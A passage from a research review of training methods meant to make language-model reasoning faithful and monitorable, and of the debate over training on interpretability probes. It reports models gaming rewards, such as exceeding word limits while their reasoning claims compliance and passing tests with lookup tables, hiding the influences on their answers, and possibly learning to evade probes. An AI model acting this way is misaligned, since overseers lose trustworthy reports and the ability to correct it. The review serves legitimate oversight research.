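These methods taught models more than a fixed phrase. Counterfactual simulation training worked on cues the model had never seen and on new subjects. After training on MMLU, the smaller gpt-oss-20b gained 28 to 47 points on science, ethics and medical questions. But most of the cues have the same form, a piece of text in the prompt that points to an option. Turpin and colleagues acknowledge that their unseen cues were fairly similar to the training ones.

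*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) proposes a harder standard, training a model on one kind of explanation and testing it on others. The evidence for such transfer is weak. Hase and Potts saw none between questions with cues and general questions. Cheah and colleagues found some transfer from inserted words to inserted opinions in Llama, with a correlation of 0.178, but none in the opposite direction and none in Qwen3. They suggest that Llama learned part of an abstract rule connecting influence with disclosure, but can't explain why only one model did.

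In another experiment, Hase and Potts moved the cue from the first question to the second. To help the simulator, the model now had to explain how it would respond to a cue it hadn't been shown. It picked one of the six training cues, apparently at random, and wrote about that, so the explanation was useless if the second question contained a different cue. This isn't a fair test of self-knowledge, because the model had no information about which cue was coming. But the same problem may explain why the gains on general questions were small, since the model also has to guess there which of its reasons will matter.

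Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, addressed this narrowness by training on more varied data. They used four kinds of influence: cues that suggest an answer, extra evidence, pressure to give wrong answers on purpose, and incentives to deceive. The questions were numerical and open-ended as well as multiple choice. They tried three training methods on three models, with three monitors. Their main score, which combines detection with the avoidance of false alarms, rose in all 27 combinations, by between 0.01 and 30.5 points out of 100. These results show that models can learn to report several kinds of influence. They don't show that models can report a new kind, because the test questions, though separate from the training data, covered the same four.

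Fu and colleagues also showed that such scores can overstate what a monitor catches. Suppose a model gives the suggested answer in 50 of 100 runs with a cue and in 20 of 100 without it. The cue must have caused at least 30 of the 50. If it caused exactly 30 and the monitor flags 35 of the 50, the monitor may have caught all 30, or it may have caught only 15 and flagged the 20 that would have occurred anyway. The true detection rate could therefore be anywhere from 50 to 100 per cent. The usual score is the top of this range. When Fu and colleagues used the bottom instead, 26 of the 27 combinations still improved, although the two scores moved in opposite directions on some individual tasks. They don't claim that higher scores prove greater faithfulness.

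One of the three methods, reinforcement learning, also rewards the behaviour that the monitor is meant to detect. A response earns 4 points if the model does what the inserted text pushes it to do and writes this in its reasoning, loses 2 if it does only one of these, and earns nothing if it does neither. A model under pressure to deceive therefore scores best by deceiving and explaining why. Like the weight of 5 in counterfactual simulation training, this reward could make a model easier to monitor but also easier to influence.

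All these methods rely on an influence that appears in the prompt. But a model can also learn a bad habit from its reward, with nothing in the prompt to reveal it. Yan and Hewitt (2026) created such cases in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. In one task, they asked models to stay within a word limit but rewarded them for exceeding it. The models learned to write up to three times the limit, while their reasoning was mostly about keeping to it. Across this and two other tasks, a monitor flagged only 18 per cent of the responses in which the model cheated.

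Yan and Hewitt argue that verbalization fine-tuning and counterfactual simulation training both require developers to know what kind of shortcut to expect. They also point out that a monitor can succeed on the usual tests just by matching the cue in the prompt to its mention in the reasoning. They didn't test whether models trained by either method would report a habit learned from a reward, but the failed transfers make this doubtful.

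Their own remedy is to describe the hidden influence in the prompt. A language model compares responses that earned different rewards and writes a description of what the reward seems to favour. They then add this description to the prompt during training, so that the model being trained learns to discuss it. This raised monitorability by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure, and nobody had to specify the shortcut in advance.

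## Making the answer depend on the written reasoning

If a model can reach its answer only through the steps it writes down, those steps must contribute to the answer. Hong and colleagues saw training produce this dependence in multiplication, where models began to use partial products that they had previously only written out. But the researchers had to know in advance which steps to look for. Others have tried to make answers depend on the written reasoning whatever its steps are.

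Reasoning can be sufficient for an answer without being necessary for it. When a model in the multiplication experiment wrote correct partial products but recalled the answer from memory, a reader could get the answer by adding up the products, but changing a product didn't change the model's answer. Necessary reasoning can also leave out the most important factor. In the loan experiment, decisions followed from reasoning that never mentioned nationality.

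### Routing information through the reasoning

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, a response consists of a prompt P, a chain of thought C and an answer A. When a model reasons faithfully, information from the prompt reaches the answer by way of the reasoning (P → C → A). A shortcut takes it straight from the prompt to the answer (P → A). The researchers set three conditions for a faithful chain of thought:

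- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low
- Completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0
- Necessity: changing C changes A

H(A | C) is how uncertain someone remains about the answer after reading only the reasoning. I(P; A | C) is how much that uncertainty would fall if the reader also saw the prompt. If a hint changed the answer and the reasoning doesn't reflect it, seeing the prompt would still help the reader predict the answer, so the reasoning is incomplete.

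The researchers estimate sufficiency from the uncertainty of a separate model that reads the reasoning. For the other two conditions, they use gradients to calculate how strongly the loss on the answer would respond to a slight change in each token's representation, then add up the shares for the prompt and the reasoning separately. A large share for the prompt suggests a shortcut.

They checked these measures on two models. When a hint had changed its answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89.4 per cent of the time, compared with 54.3 per cent for a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. All three measures ranked Qwen3 as more faithful. Another measure of necessity, which hid the reasoning and recorded how far the answer's probabilities moved, wrongly ranked DeepSeek-R1 as more faithful. This is weak evidence for the three measures, since a measure unrelated to faithfulness would still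 rank two models correctly half the time.

To train models, the researchers left the reward alone and changed how reinforcement learning updates the weights once the model has written its responses. They tried four changes:

- The update mask stops answer tokens from reading prompt tokens while the program computes the update, so the model has to learn to get the answer from the reasoning. But the model wrote the response with that connection open, so it learns under different conditions from those in which it works.
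- The gradient mask leaves the connection open and blocks only the gradient through it, so that training can't directly strengthen it.
- The CoT gradient uses only part of the usual correction to the weights. A network applies the same weights at every token, and the correction normally combines contributions from all of them. This method keeps only the contributions from the reasoning tokens.
- FACT (faithfulness-adversarial CoT training) disturbs the prompt's activations slightly, in whichever direction raises the loss most, and trains the model to cope. Details read straight from the prompt then become a less reliable basis for the answer.

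One experiment trained Gemma 3 1B on arithmetic questions with a professor's guess attached. The guess was right 75 per cent of the time, so a model could score about 75 per cent by copying it. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses and rarely mentioned them. All four changes made it mention them much more often, and the CoT gradient also made it more accurate when the guess was wrong.

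The researchers counted a mention whenever the guessed number appeared in the reasoning. Since most guesses were right, a model that did the sum properly would often write that number anyway. A causal intervention gives better evidence. They changed the guess either in the prompt or in the reasoning, measured how far each change shifted the answer's probabilities, and calculated

(effect of the change in the reasoning − effect of the change in the prompt) ÷ (sum of the two effects)

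A score of 1 means that only the reasoning affected the answer, and −1 means that only the prompt did. Ordinary training pushed the score further and further below zero. The score stayed near zero or above with the CoT gradient and the two masks, while FACT gave less consistent results. A score near zero means that the prompt affects the answer about as much as the reasoning does, so these changes weakened the shortcut but did not eliminate it.

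In the code-repair experiment, models passed the visible tests with a lookup table, and the gradient mask was the only change that did not expose this. Blocking the gradient along one path may be too weak, because training can still strengthen other paths. Disclosure was most stable with the CoT gradient, and the pattern was similar in a 12-billion-parameter model.

The reasoning often counted as disclosing the shortcut just because it contained the lookup table. In a published example, the prompt forbids lookup tables. In its reasoning, the model writes that the code doesn't handle empty input, introduces a corrected version, and then lists the expected outputs. A monitor that reads the code would catch this, but the model never writes that it is cheating. When a language model judged whether the reasoning revealed the shortcut, the results were broadly the same as those from a search for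 lookup code.

The most encouraging result came when the researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on ordinary mathematics problems and added wrong hints only in testing. Ordinary training and the CoT gradient gave similar accuracy, and both models followed the hints about equally often. But the model with ordinary training became less likely to mention a hint it had followed, while the one trained with the CoT gradient included the hint's value about 90 per cent of the time when it followed one. Nobody had rewarded it for mentioning hints, so it can't simply have learned a phrase that earned points. The researchers could not test either mask at this size because both are incompatible with the efficient software that usually computes attention.

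### A bonus for reasoning that changes the decision

It would be simpler to reward dependence directly. The researchers behind *Why2Speak* tried this with an assistant that follows a group conversation and has to decide whether to speak or stay silent. They trained Qwen3-8B with

reward = correct × (1 + 0.3 × dependence)

Dependence is 1 if the model's decision after its full reasoning differs from its decision when the reasoning is cut short, and 0 otherwise. The reward is 0 for a wrong decision, 1 for a correct decision with dependence 0, and 1.3 for a correct decision with dependence 1.

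Only two decisions are possible, so a correct response earns the bonus only if the shortened reasoning led to the wrong decision. The reward therefore favours a model that leaves the decisive point until late in its reasoning, as well as one that corrects an early mistake.

The larger problem is that cutting the reasoning short can change the decision regardless of the reasoning's content. Without any reasoning, the untrained model spoke at 98.9 per cent of the moments when it should have stayed silent. Interrupting its reasoning made it more likely to do this. So a correct decision to stay silent could earn the bonus just because the model had finished reasoning.

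The researchers measured this with a control they had left out of the reward. Cutting the untrained model's reasoning in half changed 27.7 per cent of its decisions, while replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3 per cent. The difference of 12.6 percentage points is a fairer estimate of how much the content of the first half mattered. After training with the bonus, the difference was 8.0, 11.0 and 6.3 points in three runs. With a reward for accuracy alone, it was 4.6, −7.0 and 11.0. In none of the six runs was the difference larger than in the untrained model.

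Their probes, which they kept out of training, measured when the decision became readable in the activations. Each probe's score was how often it ranked a random case where the model spoke above a random case where it stayed silent, so guessing would score 0.5. The score was 0.664 before the reasoning began, barely above the 0.631 for a classifier that saw only the conversation's text. It was still between 0.64 and 0.68 three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, then jumped to 0.976 at the end. This suggests that the untrained model settles its decision late in its reasoning instead of justifying a choice it has already made. By the end, though, the probe may only be detecting a decision already stated in the text.

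Models trained with and without the bonus showed the same pattern, so the bonus changed neither how much the reasoning mattered nor when the decision formed. In about 15 of every 16 groups of responses, all the responses earned the same reward, so the model learned nothing from those groups, which may partly explain the result. In a run with more varied responses, the share of such groups fell to about 3 in 16, but the decisions still didn't improve.

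Yu and colleagues made models better at acknowledging hints by rewarding answers that depend on the written reasoning, so the idea can work. The results in *Why2Speak* show that it matters a lot what the altered reasoning is compared with. A bonus based on the difference between real reasoning and filler would at least have rewarded content, but the researchers leave this for future work.

### The trade-off with accuracy

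Preventing a model from taking shortcuts can make it less accurate, because shortcuts often lead to the right answer. In *Why2Speak*, a version of the model trained to decide immediately, without giving any reasoning to inspect, scored 0.620 on the average of F1 for speaking and F1 for silence. The untrained model scored 0.536 when it reasoned first.

*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off directly. To reward sufficiency, the training program cuts off a "speaker" model's written reasoning after 25, 50 and 75 per cent. Three "listener" models from different developers then continue each fragment to an answer without seeing the speaker's answer. The speaker gets one point for each listener answer that matches its own, up to nine, whether or not the answer is correct.

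Sivakumaran and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus on logic and reasoning tasks, then tested them on four other sets of questions. The table shows average changes from the original models in percentage points, calculated from the published scores. Hint acknowledgment is measured with the usual hint test.

| Training | Qwen3 accuracy | Qwen3 hint acknowledgment | Phi-4 accuracy | Phi-4 hint acknowledgment |
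|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listener agreement only | −3.2 | +4.1 | −2.2 | +3.7 |
| Correct answers only | +2.8 | −2.3 | +3.1 | −1.4 |
| Both in one reward | −1.5 | −2.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Hint acknowledgment only | −4.9 | +12.6 | −4.2 | +9.0 |
| Agreement first, then correct answers | +1.8 | +2.5 | +1.5 | +2.5 |

Each reward improved its own target at the other's expense, and combining them made both worse. During combined training, agreement rose slowly and correctness barely changed. The general formula of task reward plus λ times agreement works only if a model can improve both at once, which this one mostly failed to do.

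To recover accuracy after the listener training, Sivakumaran and colleagues fine-tuned a small set of added weights on the correct answers, computing the loss only on the answers, not the reasoning. This second stage could weaken the connection between reasoning and answer that the first had trained. If the reasoning points to B and the correct answer is A, the model is still trained to answer A. Hint acknowledgment fell after this stage, from 4.1 points above the original Qwen3 to 2.5 points above it.

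All these changes are small. One of the four test sets has only 120 questions, and the hint test uses only the questions where the hint changed the answer. When the speaker trained with one randomly chosen listener instead of three, the gains in hint acknowledgment mostly disappeared, and accuracy fell below its original level on both test sets the researchers checked.

The model trained directly on the hint test improved most on that test, but on all four sets of questions it became less sensitive to errors that the researchers inserted in its reasoning. It had learned to mention hints while relying less on what it wrote, which is why a separate measure is needed. Listener training raised Qwen3's sensitivity to errors on every set, even though the reward never tested for it. So rewarding sufficient reasoning also seems to have made the reasoning somewhat more necessary.

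### Withholding reward from reasoning after the answer is settled

Parekh and Goyal trained models to leave out decorative reasoning, using a method called ProFIL (probe-filtered reinforcement learning). It targets what they call reasoning theater, the text a model writes after it could already have given the correct answer.

They locate the start of this text by forced answering. After each step of a finished chain of thought, they cut off the rest, tell the model to stop and answer, and check the result. The first step at which the forced answer is correct is the commitment point, c. If the chain has T steps, then

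share after commitment = (T − c) ÷ (T − 1)

If the reasoning has ten steps and the forced answer is correct after the fourth, the share is 6 ÷ 9, or about 0.67. A model that makes a mistake and corrects it commits only at the correction, so the method doesn't count the correction as theater. If no forced answer is correct, the share is zero.

The labels from forced answering serve to train a probe, which estimates from activations whether each step comes after the commitment point. During reinforcement learning, a frozen copy of the original model reads each new response, and the frozen probe scores the copy's activations. The reward becomes

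reward = correct × (1 if the average probe score is below τ, otherwise 0)

The threshold τ was 0.2 for programming problems and 0.5 for the other tasks. The program also cancels the update from any response above the threshold, so the model learns nothing directly from a padded response. It learns to avoid padding because training reinforces only correct responses without it. By the same rule, a wrong response becomes less likely only if its probe score is low, which could reduce accuracy somewhat.

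The clearest result is on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. The share of responses that the probe marked as theater fell from 0.267 with ordinary reinforcement learning to 0.076 with ProFIL, or from 35 of the 131 test problems to 10. Parekh and Goyal also trained a model with a plain length penalty, which took 0.000025 off the reward for every character. Its responses were the shortest of the three, but its share of theater rose to 0.374. A length penalty lowers the reward equally for useful searching and repetition of the same length, so it doesn't specifically discourage repetition. The rise from 0.267 could be chance, since the 95 per cent intervals overlap, but the gap between the length penalty and ProFIL is too wide to be chance.

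The other headline figures are weaker. The paper reports reductions of 11 to 100 per cent over four tasks, but the 100 per cent is on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the share started at only 0.6 per cent (3 responses out of 500). On exam questions the share fell from 1.6 to 0.8 per cent (8 responses to 4), and on tool use it fell from 0.527 to 0.468. In all three cases the intervals overlap.

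The main results report the best LiveCodeBench accuracy during training, which was 0.37 for ProFIL and 0.30 for ordinary training. At the end of training, accuracy was 0.183 for ProFIL and 0.214 for ordinary training. This final difference is only four problems, too few to show that ProFIL makes models worse at programming, but the final scores don't support the claim that it makes them better.

The main weakness is that Parekh and Goyal measure theater with the same probe that filtered the training. They acknowledge this and report several other checks. GPT-4.1, which saw neither the probe's scores nor its labels, judged 100 LiveCodeBench responses from each model. It rated 49 per cent as faithful after ordinary training and 73 per cent after ProFIL, and the intervals around these figures don't overlap. Using a newly trained probe, they also found a large drop in theater.

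A second judge compared pairs of responses and chose the one with more padding for its length. It picked the response from ordinary training over the one from ProFIL in 71 per cent of pairs on GSM8K, 72 per cent on tool use, 58 per cent on exam questions and 57 per cent on LiveCodeBench, where chance is 50 per cent. By this measure, ProFIL improved least on LiveCodeBench, where the probe showed the most improvement, and improved a lot on GSM8K, where the probe had found almost nothing to remove. Both judges' results support the claim that ProFIL reduces padding, but not the size of the reductions. The pairwise judge seems to be responding to something other than what the probe detects.

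The probe may partly respond to writing style. Under ordinary training, 72 per cent of the responses with high theater scores on LiveCodeBench restarted a finished solution under a heading such as "Approach" or "Explanation", compared with 3 per cent of those counted as faithful. After ProFIL, none did. Removing these restatements helps readers, but a model could learn to do it without changing how it solves problems.

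Parekh and Goyal also tried to reduce theater by adding a direction to the activations while the model was writing. With the strength set to zero, which should leave the model unchanged, they report a share of 0.080. This is hard to reconcile with their other results, because it is close to ProFIL's 0.076 and far below the 0.267 for ordinary training. The paper doesn't explain why. Each condition also had only one training run, which is a serious limitation given how much the runs in *Why2Speak* varied.

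Even if the reductions are real, they concern when the model could have answered, not what caused its answer. If a model knows the answer before it writes anything, ProFIL would train it to write less, but the remaining text could still have no effect on the answer. Parekh and Goyal make this distinction too, and claim faithfulness only in the first sense.

### How much a model can compute without writing

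Whether a model needs written reasoning also depends on its architecture. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and a later layer's results can reach an earlier layer only through a token that the model writes and then reads. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the layers can perform therefore has to pass through the text. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) expresses this limit as a number.

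Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations between one readable point, usually a token, and the next. It counts only steps that must happen in sequence. Adding eight numbers one at a time takes seven consecutive additions, but adding them in pairs takes only three rounds, because the additions within each round can happen at the same time. The definition uses the shallowest reasonably sized circuit that computes the same result. Finding this circuit is impractical, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind calculated the depth of a circuit they could write down, which gives an upper bound on the true depth.

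For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bounds range from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model. The length of the text hardly affects the bound. For the largest model, the bound is 11,322 + 20 × log₂(number of tokens), so doubling the text adds only 20.

A different architecture could greatly increase the depth. Some researchers have proposed models that feed their last activations back in as the next "thought" instead of choosing a token. If nobody can read these thoughts, a thousand of them in a row multiply the depth by about a thousand. A memory that stores activations between conversations removes the limit on depth, because each conversation can build on unreadable results from the one before.

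The depth depends heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, another Google model, produces a block of text by revising it many times. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives its depth as 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if the intermediate versions count as unreadable, and 1.1 times if they count as readable.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed a stricter rule to settle such cases before training begins. A point counts as readable only if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, if developers have added no new kinds of output, and if they haven't modified the model to treat the tokens as another type of data. For a standard transformer, their measure is roughly

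depth ≈ L × (4 × log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d the number of channels in the residual stream and S the number of tokens, with both logarithms rounded up. A model with 32 layers, 4,096 channels and 131,072 tokens has a depth of 32 × (48 + 17 + 17), or 2,624. Twice as many layers would double this. By their count, no open-source model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000, and the figure has grown slowly over recent years.

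None of the training methods above changes this limit, because they adjust a model's weights, not its architecture. The limit guarantees that long enough calculations leave some trace in the text, but nobody knows how many consecutive steps a particular deception or shortcut requires. Following a hint probably takes very few steps, so a model of any depth could do it without leaving a trace. The trace may also be unreadable. Sheffield and colleagues count tokens as readable even if reinforcement learning has turned the reasoning into gibberish, because otherwise developers couldn't calculate the depth in advance.

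GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, illustrates the difficulty. Sheffield and colleagues note that its chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than those of OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, and that this may be part of why its chain of thought is harder to monitor, but the public evidence doesn't establish the cause.

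## Probe scores as reward, and the dispute over using interpretability in training

Hong and colleagues rewarded agreement between a probe and the written reasoning, and Parekh and Goyal used a frozen probe to filter out padding. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probe scores to reward making fewer false statements, which developers want anyway. They work at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. Its plans for this kind of training, published in February 2026, set off a dispute about whether developers should use interpretability in training at all.

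### Feature rewards step by step

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Reinforcement learning against hallucinations is expensive because every claim needs checking. A long answer from Gemma 3 12B, the Google model that Prasad and colleagues used, contains about 65 checkable claims, and checking them takes a person or a stronger model with web search. Prasad and colleagues did this checking once, trained probes on the results, and then used the probes instead of the checker during reinforcement learning.

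They had Gemma write long answers to about 20,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, picked out the claims and checked each one twice by web search. Of about 5 million claims, 65 per cent were supported and 23 per cent were not, and the rest remained unclear. The researchers then trained four probes on Gemma's activations:

- The localization probe marks where each claim begins and ends.
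- The classification probe estimates how likely the claim is to be false.
- The correction probe estimates how likely a proposed correction is to fix the error.
- The retraction probe estimates how likely a withdrawal is to identify the error.

Prasad and colleagues compared the probes with Gemma's own judgment by having the untrained model grade its proposed corrections and retractions from 1 to 10. They picked the best of 256 replies to each false claim, once by probe score and once by Gemma's grade. The replies picked by probe score succeeded almost 15 percentage points more often. The activations therefore contained information about the replies that Gemma's written grades did not reflect.

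During training, Gemma writes an answer and the classification probe scores each claim. If a claim scores 0.7 or more, the program puts it in a separate prompt that tells Gemma to keep, correct or retract it. For example, if Gemma wrote that a treaty dates from 1848 and the right year is 1852, a good correction gives 1852, and a good retraction withdraws the date and expresses uncertainty. Gemma writes 32 replies, and training makes the better ones more likely.

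The original Gemma first checks whether each reply is readable and specific. An unreadable reply earns −0.2 and a vague one earns 0. The others earn

reward for a correction = c

reward for a retraction = 0.65 × (r − λ)

where c and r are the scores from the correction and retraction probes. (The program keeps c, and the quantity in brackets, between 0.1 and 0.95.) Here λ is a charge on retractions, which rises whenever they make up more than 40 per cent of the replies. If λ is 0.1 and both probes give a score of 0.8, the correction earns 0.8 and the retraction about 0.46. Nothing in these rules rewards Gemma for keeping a claim.

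The penalty for retracting is needed because retracting a false claim is easier than correcting it. After 60 of the 360 training steps, Gemma properly retracted about half of the false claims that the probes detected but properly corrected fewer than 3 per cent, though corrections became more common later.

As in ProFIL, the correction and retraction probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model can raise its score only by writing different text.

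### Where the 58 per cent comes from

Prasad and colleagues report a 58 per cent reduction in hallucinations, but that figure is for a system that keeps running the probes after training. The detection probes scan each answer as Gemma writes it. When they flag a claim, Gemma writes 32 replies, the reward probes help choose one, and the program inserts it into the answer before Gemma continues.

This table uses the published figures to compare the method with simpler setups. It shows how much each one reduced false claims relative to the original Gemma alone, averaged over three runs. Any true claim that Gemma wrongly corrected or retracted counts as a new error.

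| Setup | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Trained model without probes | 10% |
| Original model with detection probes and inserted replies | 31% |
| Trained model with detection probes and inserted replies | 57% |
| Trained model with the best of 32 replies inserted | 58% |

Training alone lowered the number of false claims from about 17.5 to 15.8 per answer. This was a side effect, because the reward applied to the replies and not to the original answers. The trained model still made about 63 claims per answer, so the improvement did not come from making fewer claims.

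The largest part of the 58 per cent, 35 percentage points, comes from the effect of inserted replies on the rest of the answer. Gemma makes fewer false claims after it has corrected one in the text. Much of this effect doesn't depend on training. In the post announcing its paper *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire acknowledges that the untrained model gets about 25 points from inserted replies.

Training mostly improved the replies. When the program inserted a single reply for each flagged claim, Gemma properly corrected or retracted 21 per cent of the flagged false claims before training and 56 per cent after.

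But after training, Gemma also gave up almost all the true claims that the probes wrongly flagged. Before training, it had kept between 29 and 44 per cent of them. This is expected, since keeping a claim never earned a reward. The change suggests that Gemma learned to accept the flag instead of judging the claim, so a retraction from the trained model is poor evidence that the model was unsure. About 85 per cent of the flags were right, so Gemma wrongly changed only about one claim per answer, but a less accurate detector would do more harm.

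Scores on most standard benchmarks stayed within about a point of the original, though MMLU fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 computing rewards with the probes for the first 300 steps, and estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost $344,064. This comparison leaves out the cost of labelling 5 million claims to train the probes. Gemini labelled those claims and also graded the final results using the same prompts, so it could have repeated any systematic mistake from the labels. The researchers checked some of its judgments by hand.

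Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results. It advertises the roughly 90-fold saving on its product page, *Understand and debug your AI model*, alongside Silico, its platform for examining and changing models.

### Whether the probes still worked

Training on a probe's score could make the probe useless afterwards. Prasad and colleagues tested this by using the reward probes to choose among 32 replies, once with the original model's activations and once with the trained model's. The chosen reply resolved the false claim about 55 per cent of the time in both cases. Goodfire takes this as a sign that it was far easier for the model to change its behaviour than its internal representations.

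The test is less sensitive than it looks. In the setup with inserted replies, choosing the best of 32 replies raised the success rate only from 56 per cent, for a single reply, to 58 per cent. If the benefit was equally small here, even a probe that chose at random would have done almost as well. A better test would give each reward probe a mixture of good and bad replies from the trained model and measure how well it separated them.

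The evidence for the detection probes is more direct. They caught about 62 per cent of the original model's false claims and 61 per cent of the trained model's, with about the same number of false alarms. However, their scores were used only to select the claims that Gemma had to reconsider, never as part of the reward, so training put less pressure on them than on the reward probes. The experiment supports the claim that a detector can remain useful after this kind of training, but it doesn't test a case where the model would get more reward by hiding what the detector looks for.

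### Intentional design and the held-out check

Goodfire presents feature rewards as a first step towards "intentional design", which its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, describes in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. Developers currently train a model, evaluate it, change the data or the reward, and try again. McGrath wants them to see what a model is about to learn from each example and choose which parts to keep.

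McGrath gives the example of a text that solves a maths problem in the voice of a pirate. Ordinary training on many such texts makes a model better at maths but also teaches it to talk like a pirate. To separate the two effects, McGrath compares the gradient with feature directions found by a sparse autoencoder. For each feature, he takes the dot product of the gradient and the feature's direction, weights it by how active the feature is, and averages over the text. A large result for a pirate feature means that training on this example would affect that feature strongly.

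A developer could then try to remove the pirate part of the gradient. McGrath concedes that simply deleting it fails, because the model learns the same habit another way. He writes that other algorithms can select what a model learns, provided they follow the principle of "not fighting gradient descent", but the essay doesn't explain how they work. Feature rewards are much simpler, because they use a probe's score in otherwise standard reinforcement learning.

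An objection to the plan predates it by several years. Steven Byrnes quotes two versions of it in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). One is from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI and wrote in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He argues that training against a detector of bad thoughts rewards a model both for having fewer of them and for having them in a form that is harder to detect.

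In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, named the practice "the Most Forbidden Technique." He argues that developers should train only on a model's output, not on what an interpretability tool reports about how the model produced it. In his view, if they train on those reports, the model learns to get favorable reports from the tool, and they lose their means of finding out when it misbehaves.

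The argument against training on probe scores applies even when the probe is accurate. Suppose a model gives 100 deceptive answers and a probe flags 90 of them. The developers train against the probe until it flags none. The model may have become honest, or it may still give 100 deceptive answers that all resemble the 10 the probe missed. The probe's result is zero in both cases, so it can't show which happened. A second tool not used in training could show this, which is why critics want to keep interpretability out of training and use it only as a check.

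McGrath accepts that the tension is real. He suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another. Tools used in training must use little compute because they run constantly, while a test before release can be slow and thorough. Developers could therefore train with sparse autoencoders and keep activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) for testing. He acknowledges that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts, so a change that defeats one may defeat others. He calls all such solutions hypothetical and thinks they need extensive testing before anyone uses them on a frontier model.

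The day after the essay appeared, a post titled *Goodfire and training on interpretability* asked whether the company was managing these risks properly. One commenter suggested that choosing among the parts of a gradient might be different from penalising bad thoughts. Another replied that the distinction would matter only if developers could identify and correctly interpret every part, because otherwise training would act through the parts they didn't understand. This is a strong objection to the general plan because current tools explain so little of a model's computation. It applies less directly to feature rewards, which don't divide up the gradient.

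### Nanda's case for doing the research

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that researchers should find out how well this kind of training works and how much it damages other tools, because nobody knows yet. He doesn't claim that developers should already train frontier models this way.

Nanda points out that all training optimizes an imperfect measure of what developers want. Most developers accept this when training on a model's behaviour and are wary of it when training on the chain of thought, but he sees no fundamental reason to rule out training on activations. Some goals may be easier to specify with activations. For example, two models can behave identically in training even though one behaves well only because it has worked out that it is being watched. A reward based on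 activations might distinguish these models, which a reward based on behaviour can't do.

Nanda also questions how much there is to lose. He knows of no lie detector he would trust, and he considers the interpretability results in Anthropic's published safety assessments experimental. If interpretability can't yet serve as a reliable final test, giving up part of it is a smaller loss than critics suppose.

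A commenter replied that the objection was to training on the last thing developers can check, not to using activations as such. If developers train on behaviour, they can still check the chain of thought, and if that becomes unreliable, they can check the activations. After training on activations, they have nothing left to check, and the absence of bad signs may only mean that the signs have become unreadable. Nanda answered that developers can examine activations with many tools. If simple probes stop working, more complex probes or activation oracles may still work, and a probe for one concept may fail while probes for other concepts keep working.

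Both positions depend on how closely the failures of different tools are related. If all the tools fail together, training on one leaves developers with no held-out check, but if they fail separately, the others can still serve as checks. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a July 2026 review of the dispute by a researcher at Aether, accepts training on any measure of alignment as long as other measures remain that are not correlated with it. The reviewer adds that tools can be correlated in at least two ways. They may have the same blind spots from the start, or they may become worse together when training targets one of them. Checking whether the tools disagree on today's model would test only for the first kind of correlation.

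The commenter also worried about the burden of proof, expecting companies to use any useful method and assume that it doesn't cause concealment unless someone shows that it does. Nanda replied that others could easily run the experiment that would expose a bad method. This would help only if companies published enough about their methods for others to repeat them.

Nanda had also offered the reassurance that frontier companies were unlikely to adopt these methods soon, because changing their training programs would be a "massive pain". Commenters disputed this for the simplest method, in which a program runs a probe on the activations and adds the probe's score to the reward. One estimated that they could build this in a few days. Nanda conceded that this version would be only fairly annoying, but still expected companies to avoid it unless it brought a significant gain.

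His other reassurance was that the probe's purpose matters. He worries less about probes that teach a model to write tidier code than about probes for deception, because developers rarely need an independent check for untidy code. *Mechanistic interpretability as reward signal for RL*, a self-published experiment, is an example of the less worrying use. It used features from a sparse autoencoder to reward individual tokens as the model solved school mathematics problems, alongside a reward for the right answer. Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy rose from 64 to 83 per cent, compared with 76 per cent when the same features were used to score whole responses.

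### Byrnes and the separation of beliefs from desires

Byrnes, who studies how AI systems could be designed more like the brain, agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about language models, for which he considers the straightforward version of the technique "almost definitely a very bad idea". He defends its use in a different kind of system, and his argument starts from human compassion.

People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even when they can't see the friend. The brain's reward therefore depends on a belief, which is an internal state. In this respect the brain already trains on something like interpretability, yet most people don't learn to stop knowing that their friends are suffering.

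Byrnes explains this by separating beliefs from desires. In his simplified model, a person's beliefs about a plan are a list of numbers b, and desires are a list of weights w that turn them into a score:

value of a plan = w · b

In people, prediction errors update beliefs. If someone expects a friend to be well and learns that the friend is ill, the belief changes, however unpleasant the new one is. A reward can change how much a person wants an outcome, but it can't directly rewrite the belief that triggered it. Reinforcement learning on a language model has no such separation, because the reward can change any of the model's weights, including those that produce the activations a probe reads.

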